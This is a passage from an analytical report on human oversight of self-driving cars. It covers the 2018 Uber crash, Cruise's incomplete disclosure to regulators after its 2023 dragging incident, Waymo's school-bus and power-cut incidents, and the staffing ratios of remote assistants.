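The low figure also complicates the usual explanation of Vasquez's inattention, which is that she had come to trust a car that rarely failed. If she had to intervene about every 13 miles, she would have done so roughly once per loop, or dozens of times over her 73 loops. But most of those interventions might have been responses to harmless oddities or to alerts from the car. On the final trip, an alert warned her that the system was about to disengage, and she took over three seconds later. After enough alerts like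 this, a driver could come to believe that the car will always alert her when she needs to take over. Uber could have tested this explanation, because it asked drivers to mark each takeover on a tablet as either potentially hazardous or merely unusual.

The best-known internal warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations. On 13 March, five days before the crash, he emailed the head of the self-driving unit, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information made the email public in December 2018 in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller complained that Uber's cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", that safety drivers lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. The last complaint is consistent with Uber's decision to retrain, rather than dismiss,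 the nine drivers who had used their phones.

Miller also wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That would be about 14 cases in one month. But Uber's records, which the NTSB examined, listed only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes, or Uber may have failed to record some incidents properly. Smart Cities Dive reported that Miller named several accidents that he said nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.

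The manager proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The five days between his email and the crash are too short a time to show that executives had rejected his advice, although they could have suspended testing while they considered it. The email is stronger evidence that a manager close to the tests could see the danger without hindsight.

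### The dispute over blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea resolved only the case against Vasquez and does not show how much responsibility Uber bore, though Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* treated it as settling the debate over who was responsible.

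The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the crash's probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, but readers could easily mistake "probable cause" for blame.

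Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, objected to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the NTSB described inattention as a normal result of monitoring reliable automation, then singled out the person whom Uber had put in that position. In his view, safety agencies tend to name whoever had the last chance to prevent a crash. Uber had far more time and money to prevent this one, and it removed the second operator.

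Green makes a good case that Uber shared responsibility, but he goes too far in calling Vasquez's behaviour inevitable. Many people's minds would wander on a familiar loop, but playing a television programme is a choice, and she had put the phone in place before driving off. To show that her circumstances made this inevitable, Green would need evidence that most safety drivers in the same position did something similar, and Uber's records are too poor to establish whether they did.

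Green also argues that Vasquez could expect the car to request a takeover in good time. That expectation would be reasonable for a finished Level 3 car, but Uber had told its safety drivers to monitor the road constantly and intervene in emergencies themselves.

Accounts also differ on what Vasquez was looking at. Green reports her claim that she was using Slack, a messaging app, for work. But she had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's records contradict her claim that she was using it. The streaming records cannot prove that she was watching, but the camera shows her repeatedly looking towards where she had put a phone. The evidence therefore favours the NTSB's conclusion that her personal phone distracted her.

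Vasquez and Uber can both be responsible for the crash. She broke a rule she knew about, and Uber relied on that rule but rarely checked whether drivers followed it. The NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". If he was right, replacing one driver with another would have left much of the danger in place.

### Drift, or safeguards that never existed

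Uber's removal of the second operator largely meets the test for drift. Uber gave an operational reason for the change, and the NTSB's account includes no assessment of what the second operator had contributed to safety. The tablet replaced only the laptop, and Uber did not measure how well drivers watched the road once they worked alone. Uber could have reversed the change at any time, as Miller asked. Arizona required no application to test automated vehicles, so Uber did not need the state's approval for the new staffing.

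Uber made the change deliberately within about two months, so it was less gradual than the drift Rasmussen and Dekker described. It still counts as drift in the most important respect, because Uber decided to use fewer people but, as far as the evidence shows, did not decide to accept more risk.

Most of the other weaknesses are harder to call drift, because there is no evidence that Uber's practice had once been better:

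| Safeguard | Position at the time of the crash | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Removed in September and October 2017 | Erosion |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system drove | A design choice, with no sign that it had ever been on in autonomous mode |
| Review of cabin video | Rare and poorly documented | Weak, but no evidence of a decline |
| Drug testing | Required by policy, applied sporadically | Weak, but no evidence of a decline |
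| Safety plan and safety division | None | Absence |

The NTSB established that Uber had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash, but not whether it had ever had one. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests an earlier plan, so the self-driving unit, which Uber set up in 2015, probably never had one. Without a plan, any weakening of supervision was also harder to notice. If Uber had written a plan that assumed two operators per car, managers would have had to revise it before removing one.

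Separate decisions may also have compounded one another, as in Rasmussen's ferry example. Engineers restricted automatic braking on the assumption that a safety driver would step in, and the company then removed the colleague who might have kept that driver attentive. The case supports Rasmussen's account of how safeguards weaken more firmly than his claim that cost pressure weakens them. Uber's stated reason for the new staffing is good evidence of a commercial benefit. However, the evidence that a deadline led to the staffing change comes only from the press, and there is no evidence that a deadline made Vasquez look at her phone.

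### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, it had made changes that the NTSB described in detail:

- **Crew:** Uber put a second operator back in every car to record events and keep a second watch on the road.
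- **Shifts:** It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The previous limit was ten hours.
- **Attention:** A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- **Braking:** Volvo's emergency braking stayed on in autonomous mode. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let its software brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash.
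- **Detection:** The software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- **Training and drug tests:** Operators had to complete at least 30 hours of new training. Uber began to carry out the drug tests that its policy required.
- **Reporting:** Any employee could raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.
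- **Organisation:** Uber created a safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, and hired experienced safety managers to run it.

Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result shows that they had corrected this failure but is little evidence about other failures.

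Uber also began setting up a safety management system, which it expected to complete by 2024. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber therefore never had to keep the second operator and shorter shifts through the launch of its own robotaxi service.

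## Investigations of failed escalation at Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo went further than Uber by carrying paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Without a safety driver, a problem has to reach someone outside the car who can act on it. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. More than 100 employees learned of this before the company briefed its federal regulator, but nobody mentioned the dragging at the briefing. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

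### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, had charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

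The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators. Cruise and GM hired the firm, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The firm did not interview the regulators or assess the safety of Cruise's operations. The report is therefore good evidence of who knew about the dragging and when, but it cannot show whether Cruise had too few remote staff or had let their work deteriorate.

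The car moved because its software had misclassified the collision. According to Cruise, the software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. After a minor collision, the car was programmed to pull out of traffic, which could mean driving up to 100 feet or a full block to find a safe place. It stopped after 20 feet because it detected interference with a tyre.

Remote assistants in Arizona could do little to stop the car. Fortune (2024) reported that it had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video reached their screens. A federal official later put its speed at about 7.5 mph. The car would have covered 20 feet in about two seconds at that speed, or perhaps four if it was accelerating from a stop. Even an alert assistant with a remote stop button would probably have been too late.

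What the assistants saw matters more for the hours that followed. In Cruise's interviews, one recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another recalled seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two assistants only after large job cuts at Cruise. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the firm could not establish whether either had understood that the woman was under the moving car.

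### What Cruise's staff knew, hour by hour

Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the night and the following day from messages, meeting notes and interviews:

| Time | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 9:40 to 10:30 p.m. | Support staff reach the scene. A contractor sees blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped, and photographs the trail. |
| By 11:30 p.m. | Cruise raises the incident to its highest severity level and pages up to 200 more employees. |
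| 12:16 a.m. | Communications staff draft a statement that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. They do not yet know that this is wrong. |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but Cruise's system notifies nobody until 6:28. |
| 3:45 a.m. | The director of systems integrity tells a chat channel with 77 employees in it that the car may have moved with the woman underneath. |
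| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging. |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to correct the company's public statement. |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs federal regulators. |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the California DMV. |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written crash report with the federal regulator, without mentioning the dragging. |

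For the first six hours, few people, if any, understood the evidence. A manager had told the contractor to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual channel, which he took as a way to protect the woman's privacy. The remote assistance centre's data also showed the car's movements, but Quinn Emanuel found nobody who had checked them before the director of systems integrity did.

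Most of the response team was busy with the press. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and senior staff concentrated on correcting them. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but one interviewee said that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive", and other facts appeared to support this account. Rasmussen's effort gradient predicts this behaviour, but evidence from one night is not enough to tell whether Cruise had followed the procedure better in earlier years.

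The warning eventually reached people who could act on it. Shortly after noon, engineers asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the cars' ability to detect people underneath them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. That record is very weak evidence of how the cars would behave with a person underneath, because they had hardly ever been in that situation.

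### What Cruise told regulators

Before the briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team still planned to play the full video and explain the movement only if the officials asked. During the briefing, the video kept freezing because of the presenter's home internet connection. On one showing, he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Gizmodo quoted the law firm's finding that Cruise's employees "remained silent" about what the officials probably could not see.

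Some of what they did say made matters worse. An official asked whether remote assistance and the sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian. The presenter said both could, although less than two hours later Cruise's engineers were discussing how to improve that detection. He may have meant that they could detect her once the car had finally stopped. Some attendees also recalled him saying that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but the officials could easily have concluded that the car had never moved.

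Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., and the agency discovered the dragging by watching it. The DMV says that the video at its briefing ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said the full video was shown, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video but that connection problems might have hidden the dragging.

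The firm was right to treat this dispute as secondary, because nobody verbally told the DMV about the dragging. Even with a perfect connection, the DMV might have missed it, because the full video shows nine camera views at once and the dragging appears in one of them. A Cruise vice-president who helped brief the mayor's office that morning said she had watched the video without noticing the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer, who sat through the DMV briefing, said he left still unaware of it.

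The written reports omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it for Cruise said he did not know about the dragging, and the managers responsible for approving his draft did not add it. A week later, he asked colleagues for updates on the incident, particularly the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and told NHTSA that there was nothing new. Cruise described the dragging in a report to the agency on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

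Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise's employees said they had shown the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials on 3 October and discussed the dragging with them, which supports that conclusion. However, two interviewees had heard that someone who attended the DMV briefing was relieved that the officials had not noticed. This account is second-hand, but if true, at least one employee knew that the DMV had missed something important and did not correct it. That would be a failure of escalation even if nobody planned to hide anything.

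### Commercial pressure or poor judgement

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. It did not list competition from other robotaxi companies as a cause.

The best evidence of commercial pressure is how Cruise handled the press. The company wanted to expand in San Francisco, and Vogt's team had already arranged to discuss a larger fleet with the DMV's director on the day after the crash. Executives described the company as under siege. After they learned of the dragging, they left the original public statement unchanged to avoid another round of bad headlines, and communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. Cruise had an obvious commercial interest in its reputation, but the law firm that investigated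 did not report that anyone had weighed disclosure against lost revenue.

Keeping the fleet running also suited Cruise commercially, but the documented reason was the cars' safety record. Cruise failed in judgement and disclosure when it relied on a video without explaining what it showed, sent different people to different briefings and read the reporting rule too narrowly. Giving a paralegal so much responsibility may have saved lawyers' time, but there is no evidence that Cruise did it to save money.

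The disclosure failure is also hard to call drift, because playing a video and waiting for questions was Cruise's usual practice rather than a decline from a better one. That practice would seem to work as long as the important events were easy to see and the officials asked about them, so Cruise could have used it for years without noticing the flaw.

### The penalties and the end of the service

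The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. By January 2024, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating the company, as IoT World Today reported. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- In June, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500.
- In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully.
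- In November, it agreed with the Justice Department to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. The firm had worked for Cruise and GM, and said its conclusion was based on the evidence reviewed so far. Companies have reasons to settle criminal cases they might have won, so the admission does not show what each employee intended, but it makes the innocent explanation of the written reports harder to accept in full.

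In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash and the suspension had set Cruise back badly, but GM's stated reasons were commercial, so the crash alone does not explain why the programme ended.

### A school bus in Austin

In Waymo's case, the car did request help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH007. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

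The car's software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, three of them before the software sent its question. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo had recently fixed a different fault around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after a software release in August 2025, cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and had fixed the software across its fleet by 17 November. The January car waited for the assistant's answer before moving, so the earlier fault does not explain why it left.

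Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off children. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Waymo refused, saying that its performance had improved materially since the update and was better than that of human drivers around school buses. The request was another form of escalation, from people who had seen the problem to a company that could pause the service. It failed because Waymo disagreed about the risk, not because the request didn't reach the company.

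In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the 2025 recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) cites the agency's filing as showing that most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction. The post also reports Waymo's statement that the company had received no citations since March. Neither account gives the number of cases that involved a remote assistant, so they do not show whether the January error was part of a pattern.

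As of September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary, and the board had not named a probable cause. It had expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put a final report in early 2027.

### Why the car acted on a wrong answer

Five weeks after the incident, Waymo told Senator Markey's inquiry that its cars could reject bad advice from remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, similarly wrote that its system acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. The robotaxi company Zoox wrote that its cars would not follow guidance that conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk.

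The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the school-bus incident cast doubt on these assurances. It asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. The assistant was in Michigan, while the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. Waymo says the typical one-way delay to American centres is 150 milliseconds. That is far too short to matter when a bus's stop arms have been out long enough for several cars to pass, although the NTSB has not reported the delay on this call.

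A better explanation is that the companies' assurance can hold when an assistant suggests a dangerous path but fail when an assistant gives wrong information. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can compare that path with what its sensors detect and reject it. Waymo's letter gives a similar example. In the bus case, however, the software requested information about the signals, and a person's answer is only useful if the software gives it some weight. Unless the software has its own strong evidence that the signals are on, it has no basis for rejecting a "No".

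Waymo also describes remote assistance as a safety redundancy, because its software may ask for more context even when it could confidently proceed. In Austin, the car had stopped, which was the safe action, but the remote assistant's answer of "No" led it to set off again. Redundancy would have required the assistant's answer and a second, independent check to agree before the car moved. The NTSB has not said whether the software made any further check before setting off.

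### When a safety check becomes a quick confirmation

The assistant may have answered wrongly because they had given the same reply to similar requests so often that they no longer treated the question as a safety check. Routine confirmation of this kind would be a failure of escalation that is hard to see, because the record of requests and replies would look the same as before.

Waymo's description of the job includes some conditions that could produce this habit. Exchanges typically last seconds, after which the assistant returns to a pool to wait for another car. Waymo measures its assistants on both speed and accuracy. It also says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers them. This reduces the cars' dependence on people, but it could also lead assistants to think their answers rarely matter.

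Other parts of the job discourage the habit. Waymo checks samples of its assistants' work and coaches them monthly. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before handling live requests again. This penalty gives assistants a strong reason to look carefully, provided their mistakes are likely to be found.

Checking a random sample of answers may miss this error. In a hypothetical example, the bus's signals are on in 1 of every 50 cases in which a car asks this question. An assistant who always answered "No" would be right 98% of the time. If a supervisor checked 20 of those answers each month, there would be a 67% chance that all 20 involved buses with their signals off, and the assistant would get a perfect score. The supervisor would do better to check cases in which the signals were on.

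The real proportion could be very different, which would change the explanation. If the software asks mainly about buses stopped at the roadside, the right answer might usually be "Yes". An assistant confirming out of habit would then tend to give wrong "Yes" answers, making cars wait needlessly, and habit would not explain a wrong "No". The assistant in Austin may instead have had a poor view of the stop arms, taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, or pressed the wrong button.

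Neither investigation shows that routine confirmation happened. Cruise's car began to pull over before its remote assistants had seen the video, so it was not acting on a hurried approval. The NTSB has established that the Waymo assistant's answer was wrong, but its preliminary account does not give how long the assistant took, how many requests they had handled that morning or how they usually answered this question. One wrong answer does not prove that assistants' attention had declined. If they answered 1,000 such questions a week with a steady error rate of one in 1,000, Waymo should expect about one wrong answer a week.

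Investigators could test the explanation with Waymo's logs, which record every exchange between an assistant and a car. If confirmation had become routine, assistants should have answered the same kind of question faster over the months, and their mistakes should be concentrated in cases where the usual answer was wrong. Faster answers alone would not be enough evidence, because assistants also speed up as they gain skill. Waymo declined to give Senator Markey its incident-level logs, which it regards as confidential business information.

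## Operating records of robotaxi fleets: fewer people per vehicle

Outsiders don't have Waymo's logs, so they have to judge remote assistance from a few published totals, and companies count their staff in different ways. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that each car got help for 2 to 4% of its driving time. These accounts could both be right, because operations workers do many jobs besides answering requests. But the two staffing figures differ more than twentyfold, so a staffing ratio is of little use without an explanation of which workers it includes.

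In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. That seems to be less than half as many assistants per vehicle as Cruise described, but the 3,000 vehicles include those that are parked, charging or being cleaned. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles in an average hour. If the cars averaged 15 mph, a guess for city traffic, about 1,600 were driving at any moment, or 23 per assistant. At 20 mph, there would be 17 per assistant. If Cruise counted only cars in service, Waymo in 2026 may have had about as many assistants per moving car as Cruise had in 2023.

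The February figures are also out of date. Waymo served six cities then. By 1 September it ran driverless services in 13 metropolitan areas and still kept its exact fleet sizes private, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in August. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover about 57 vehicles, but it may well have hired more.

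### How much help a ratio allows

Whether 43 cars per person is too many depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. The assistants' load is the share of their time that requests take up:

load = (requests per vehicle-hour × vehicles × minutes per request) ÷ (assistants × 60)

Suppose all 3,000 of Waymo's cars are out and each request takes one minute. Seventy assistants can supply 4,200 minutes of help an hour, enough for 1.4 requests per vehicle-hour. If requests come in faster than that, the queue grows until demand falls or more staff log on. Because requests come in clusters, some cars have to wait even before demand reaches the assistants' full capacity.

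Waymo does not disclose how often its cars need help, but its other figures limit how much help they could be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week. Over 400,000 rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes of human attention per ride, or one minute for every 5.7 miles. At an average of 15 mph, staff could be attending to a car for no more than about 4% of its driving time. This rules out the popular suspicion that people in an office secretly drive the cars, but it does not show whether the staff are overloaded, because the maximum is the same whether they are busy 20% or 90% of the time.

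Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that better software has materially reduced requests per mile. The company expects this to continue and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly. That is reasonable, but the number of requests can fall much faster than the time spent on them. Suppose a car makes three requests in a shift, two easy ones that take 20 seconds each and a hard one that takes two minutes. If an update removes the easy ones, requests fall by two-thirds, but the time they take falls by only a quarter, from 160 seconds to 120. A company that tripled the number of cars per assistant to match the fall in requests would more than double each assistant's workload.

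Motional gave Markey one of the few figures that show change over time. About 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by early 2026. Its software has evidently become better at getting around parked vans, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, and the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

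### What seven companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers how often remote staff help their vehicles, how many vehicles each person covers, and in which crashes or near misses remote assistance had played a part. None would disclose how often staff help, his office reported (Markey, 2026). Several called the information a trade secret. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, added that companies have no standard definitions for these measures, so comparing them could mislead.

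May Mobility has a point. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey found the discrepancy unexplained. The two figures most likely cover different events, since California designed its disengagement reports around test drivers taking the wheel. This is a good reason to adopt a common definition, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

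Waymo's letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but it also gives figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles, an average of about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo has not released the ratio at the busiest hour, which would be more useful.

The companies were more open about other aspects of the work:

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Typical shift |
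|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | No figure | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | No figure |
| Nuro | No | 200 | No figure |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | No figure | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool used only in training | 150 in the US, 250 overseas | About 9 hours |
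| Zoox | No | At worst 333 | No figure |

An extra tenth of a second changes little at Waymo, whose remote assistants take seconds to answer. Markey's office nevertheless treats the varied delays as a serious risk, and criticises Waymo in particular because its Philippine centres are slower than its American ones. Delay matters far more to someone who is steering. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its vehicles as a last resort, gave no figure for its delay.

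Licensing rules also differed between companies. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. The other companies require an American licence, though Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. Waymo trains its overseas staff in local road rules and leaves collisions and other emergencies to a team in the United States. Comparing error rates between centres would show whether the type of licence makes a difference.

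The shifts deserve at least as much attention as the licences. Aurora runs 12-hour day and night shifts, with breaks away from the desk and time off for staff who report fatigue. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. A company under commercial pressure could easily save money by cutting such breaks. Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

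### Whether an assistant who advises is also driving

Waymo's main reply to Markey was that its assistants advise but do not drive, and that nobody expects them to prevent a collision. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it cannot settle whether assistants do some of the driving, because critics dispute the definition in the industry's best-practice document.

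Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that software can be in charge of driving without doing all of it. If a car asks a person what colour a traffic light is, he says, that person is doing part of the driving. Waymo calls the answer just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He suggests that Waymo's cars could be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever they ask for help.

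He is persuasive about the traffic light, where the software may have no good way to check the answer. The Level 2 comparison is weaker, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout and prevent collisions, while a Waymo assistant answers one question and the car keeps detecting cyclists on its own. The work falls somewhere between the two descriptions, and is closer to driving when the assistant supplies a fact than when the assistant supplies a route.

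The label affects cost, because regulators who treated the work as driving would have grounds to set rules on licences, sobriety and the number of cars per person. Koopman thinks it is better to ask whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough.

### Tesla's monitors leave the car

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car as a safety monitor. In December it tested cars with nobody aboard. On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk announced the first rides without a monitor, and Tesla's head of AI said they involved "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reported that the other cars kept their monitors.

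A passenger's video showed another car following close behind the robotaxi. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, concluded that Tesla had moved its monitors to chase cars. That is plausible, although BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for. If Hurd is right, the first rides without monitors on board saved no labour, because each robotaxi still needed at least one person on the road in a second car.

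Bonk reported that all 170 Austin rides recorded in August in a crowd-sourced log covering 54 cars had no monitor. The log may have missed a few monitored cars, because people who log their rides are not a random sample of passengers. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that no monitor is in the car. Neither the ride log nor the mileage shows how many chase cars remained or how many remote staff were on duty.

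The order of these steps resembles planned removal. Tesla tested empty cars before it sold rides in them, started with a few vehicles, apparently kept people close by at first, and could have put the monitors back. But the evidence behind its decision is missing. Such evidence might show, for instance, that monitors had intervened to prevent harm less than once in a given number of miles, and that this rate had stayed below a limit set beforehand. In his announcement, Musk congratulated the AI team, which does not help an outsider tell whether the decision was based on safety or a deadline.

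Interventions can also become rarer because the software hands over control less often. Hurd describes a recent change to Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software in Tesla's customer cars. After certain errors, the software used to hand control to the driver at once, but it now keeps trying to recover by itself. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human takeovers, this happened twice and worked both times. Without the change, the same trip would have included two handovers. The new behaviour may be an improvement, but two successes are far too few to show that, and the number of takeovers would have fallen even if the recoveries were risky.

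### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a human assistant and waits for the answer before the car proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which added to street congestion.

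In a later filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars handled dark traffic signals from noon without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., it began recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo did not explain why the trouble started then, but the sun was setting and evening traffic was building. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park cars or return them to the depot.

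Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the state defines as periods of at least two minutes when a car cannot proceed without outside help. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stoppages with the number of cars. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remainder, about 63, matches the number of cars that SFCTA says people had to retrieve.

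Waymo points out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The total also doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted, because a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car.

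The load formula shows how easily this could happen. If all 829 cars were out at once, and all 70 assistants Waymo had two months later did nothing but confirm dark signals at one minute each, they could handle about five requests per car per hour. A car crossing the city centre can meet five traffic lights in a few minutes, and the assistants also had five other cities to serve. The system could therefore cope only while the cars crossed most dark signals without requesting confirmation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

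Once cars stop, each request can also take longer to resolve. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Clearing a car at the back of a line does not help until someone clears the car at the front. Remote assistance that treats every car separately is poorly suited to such blockages.

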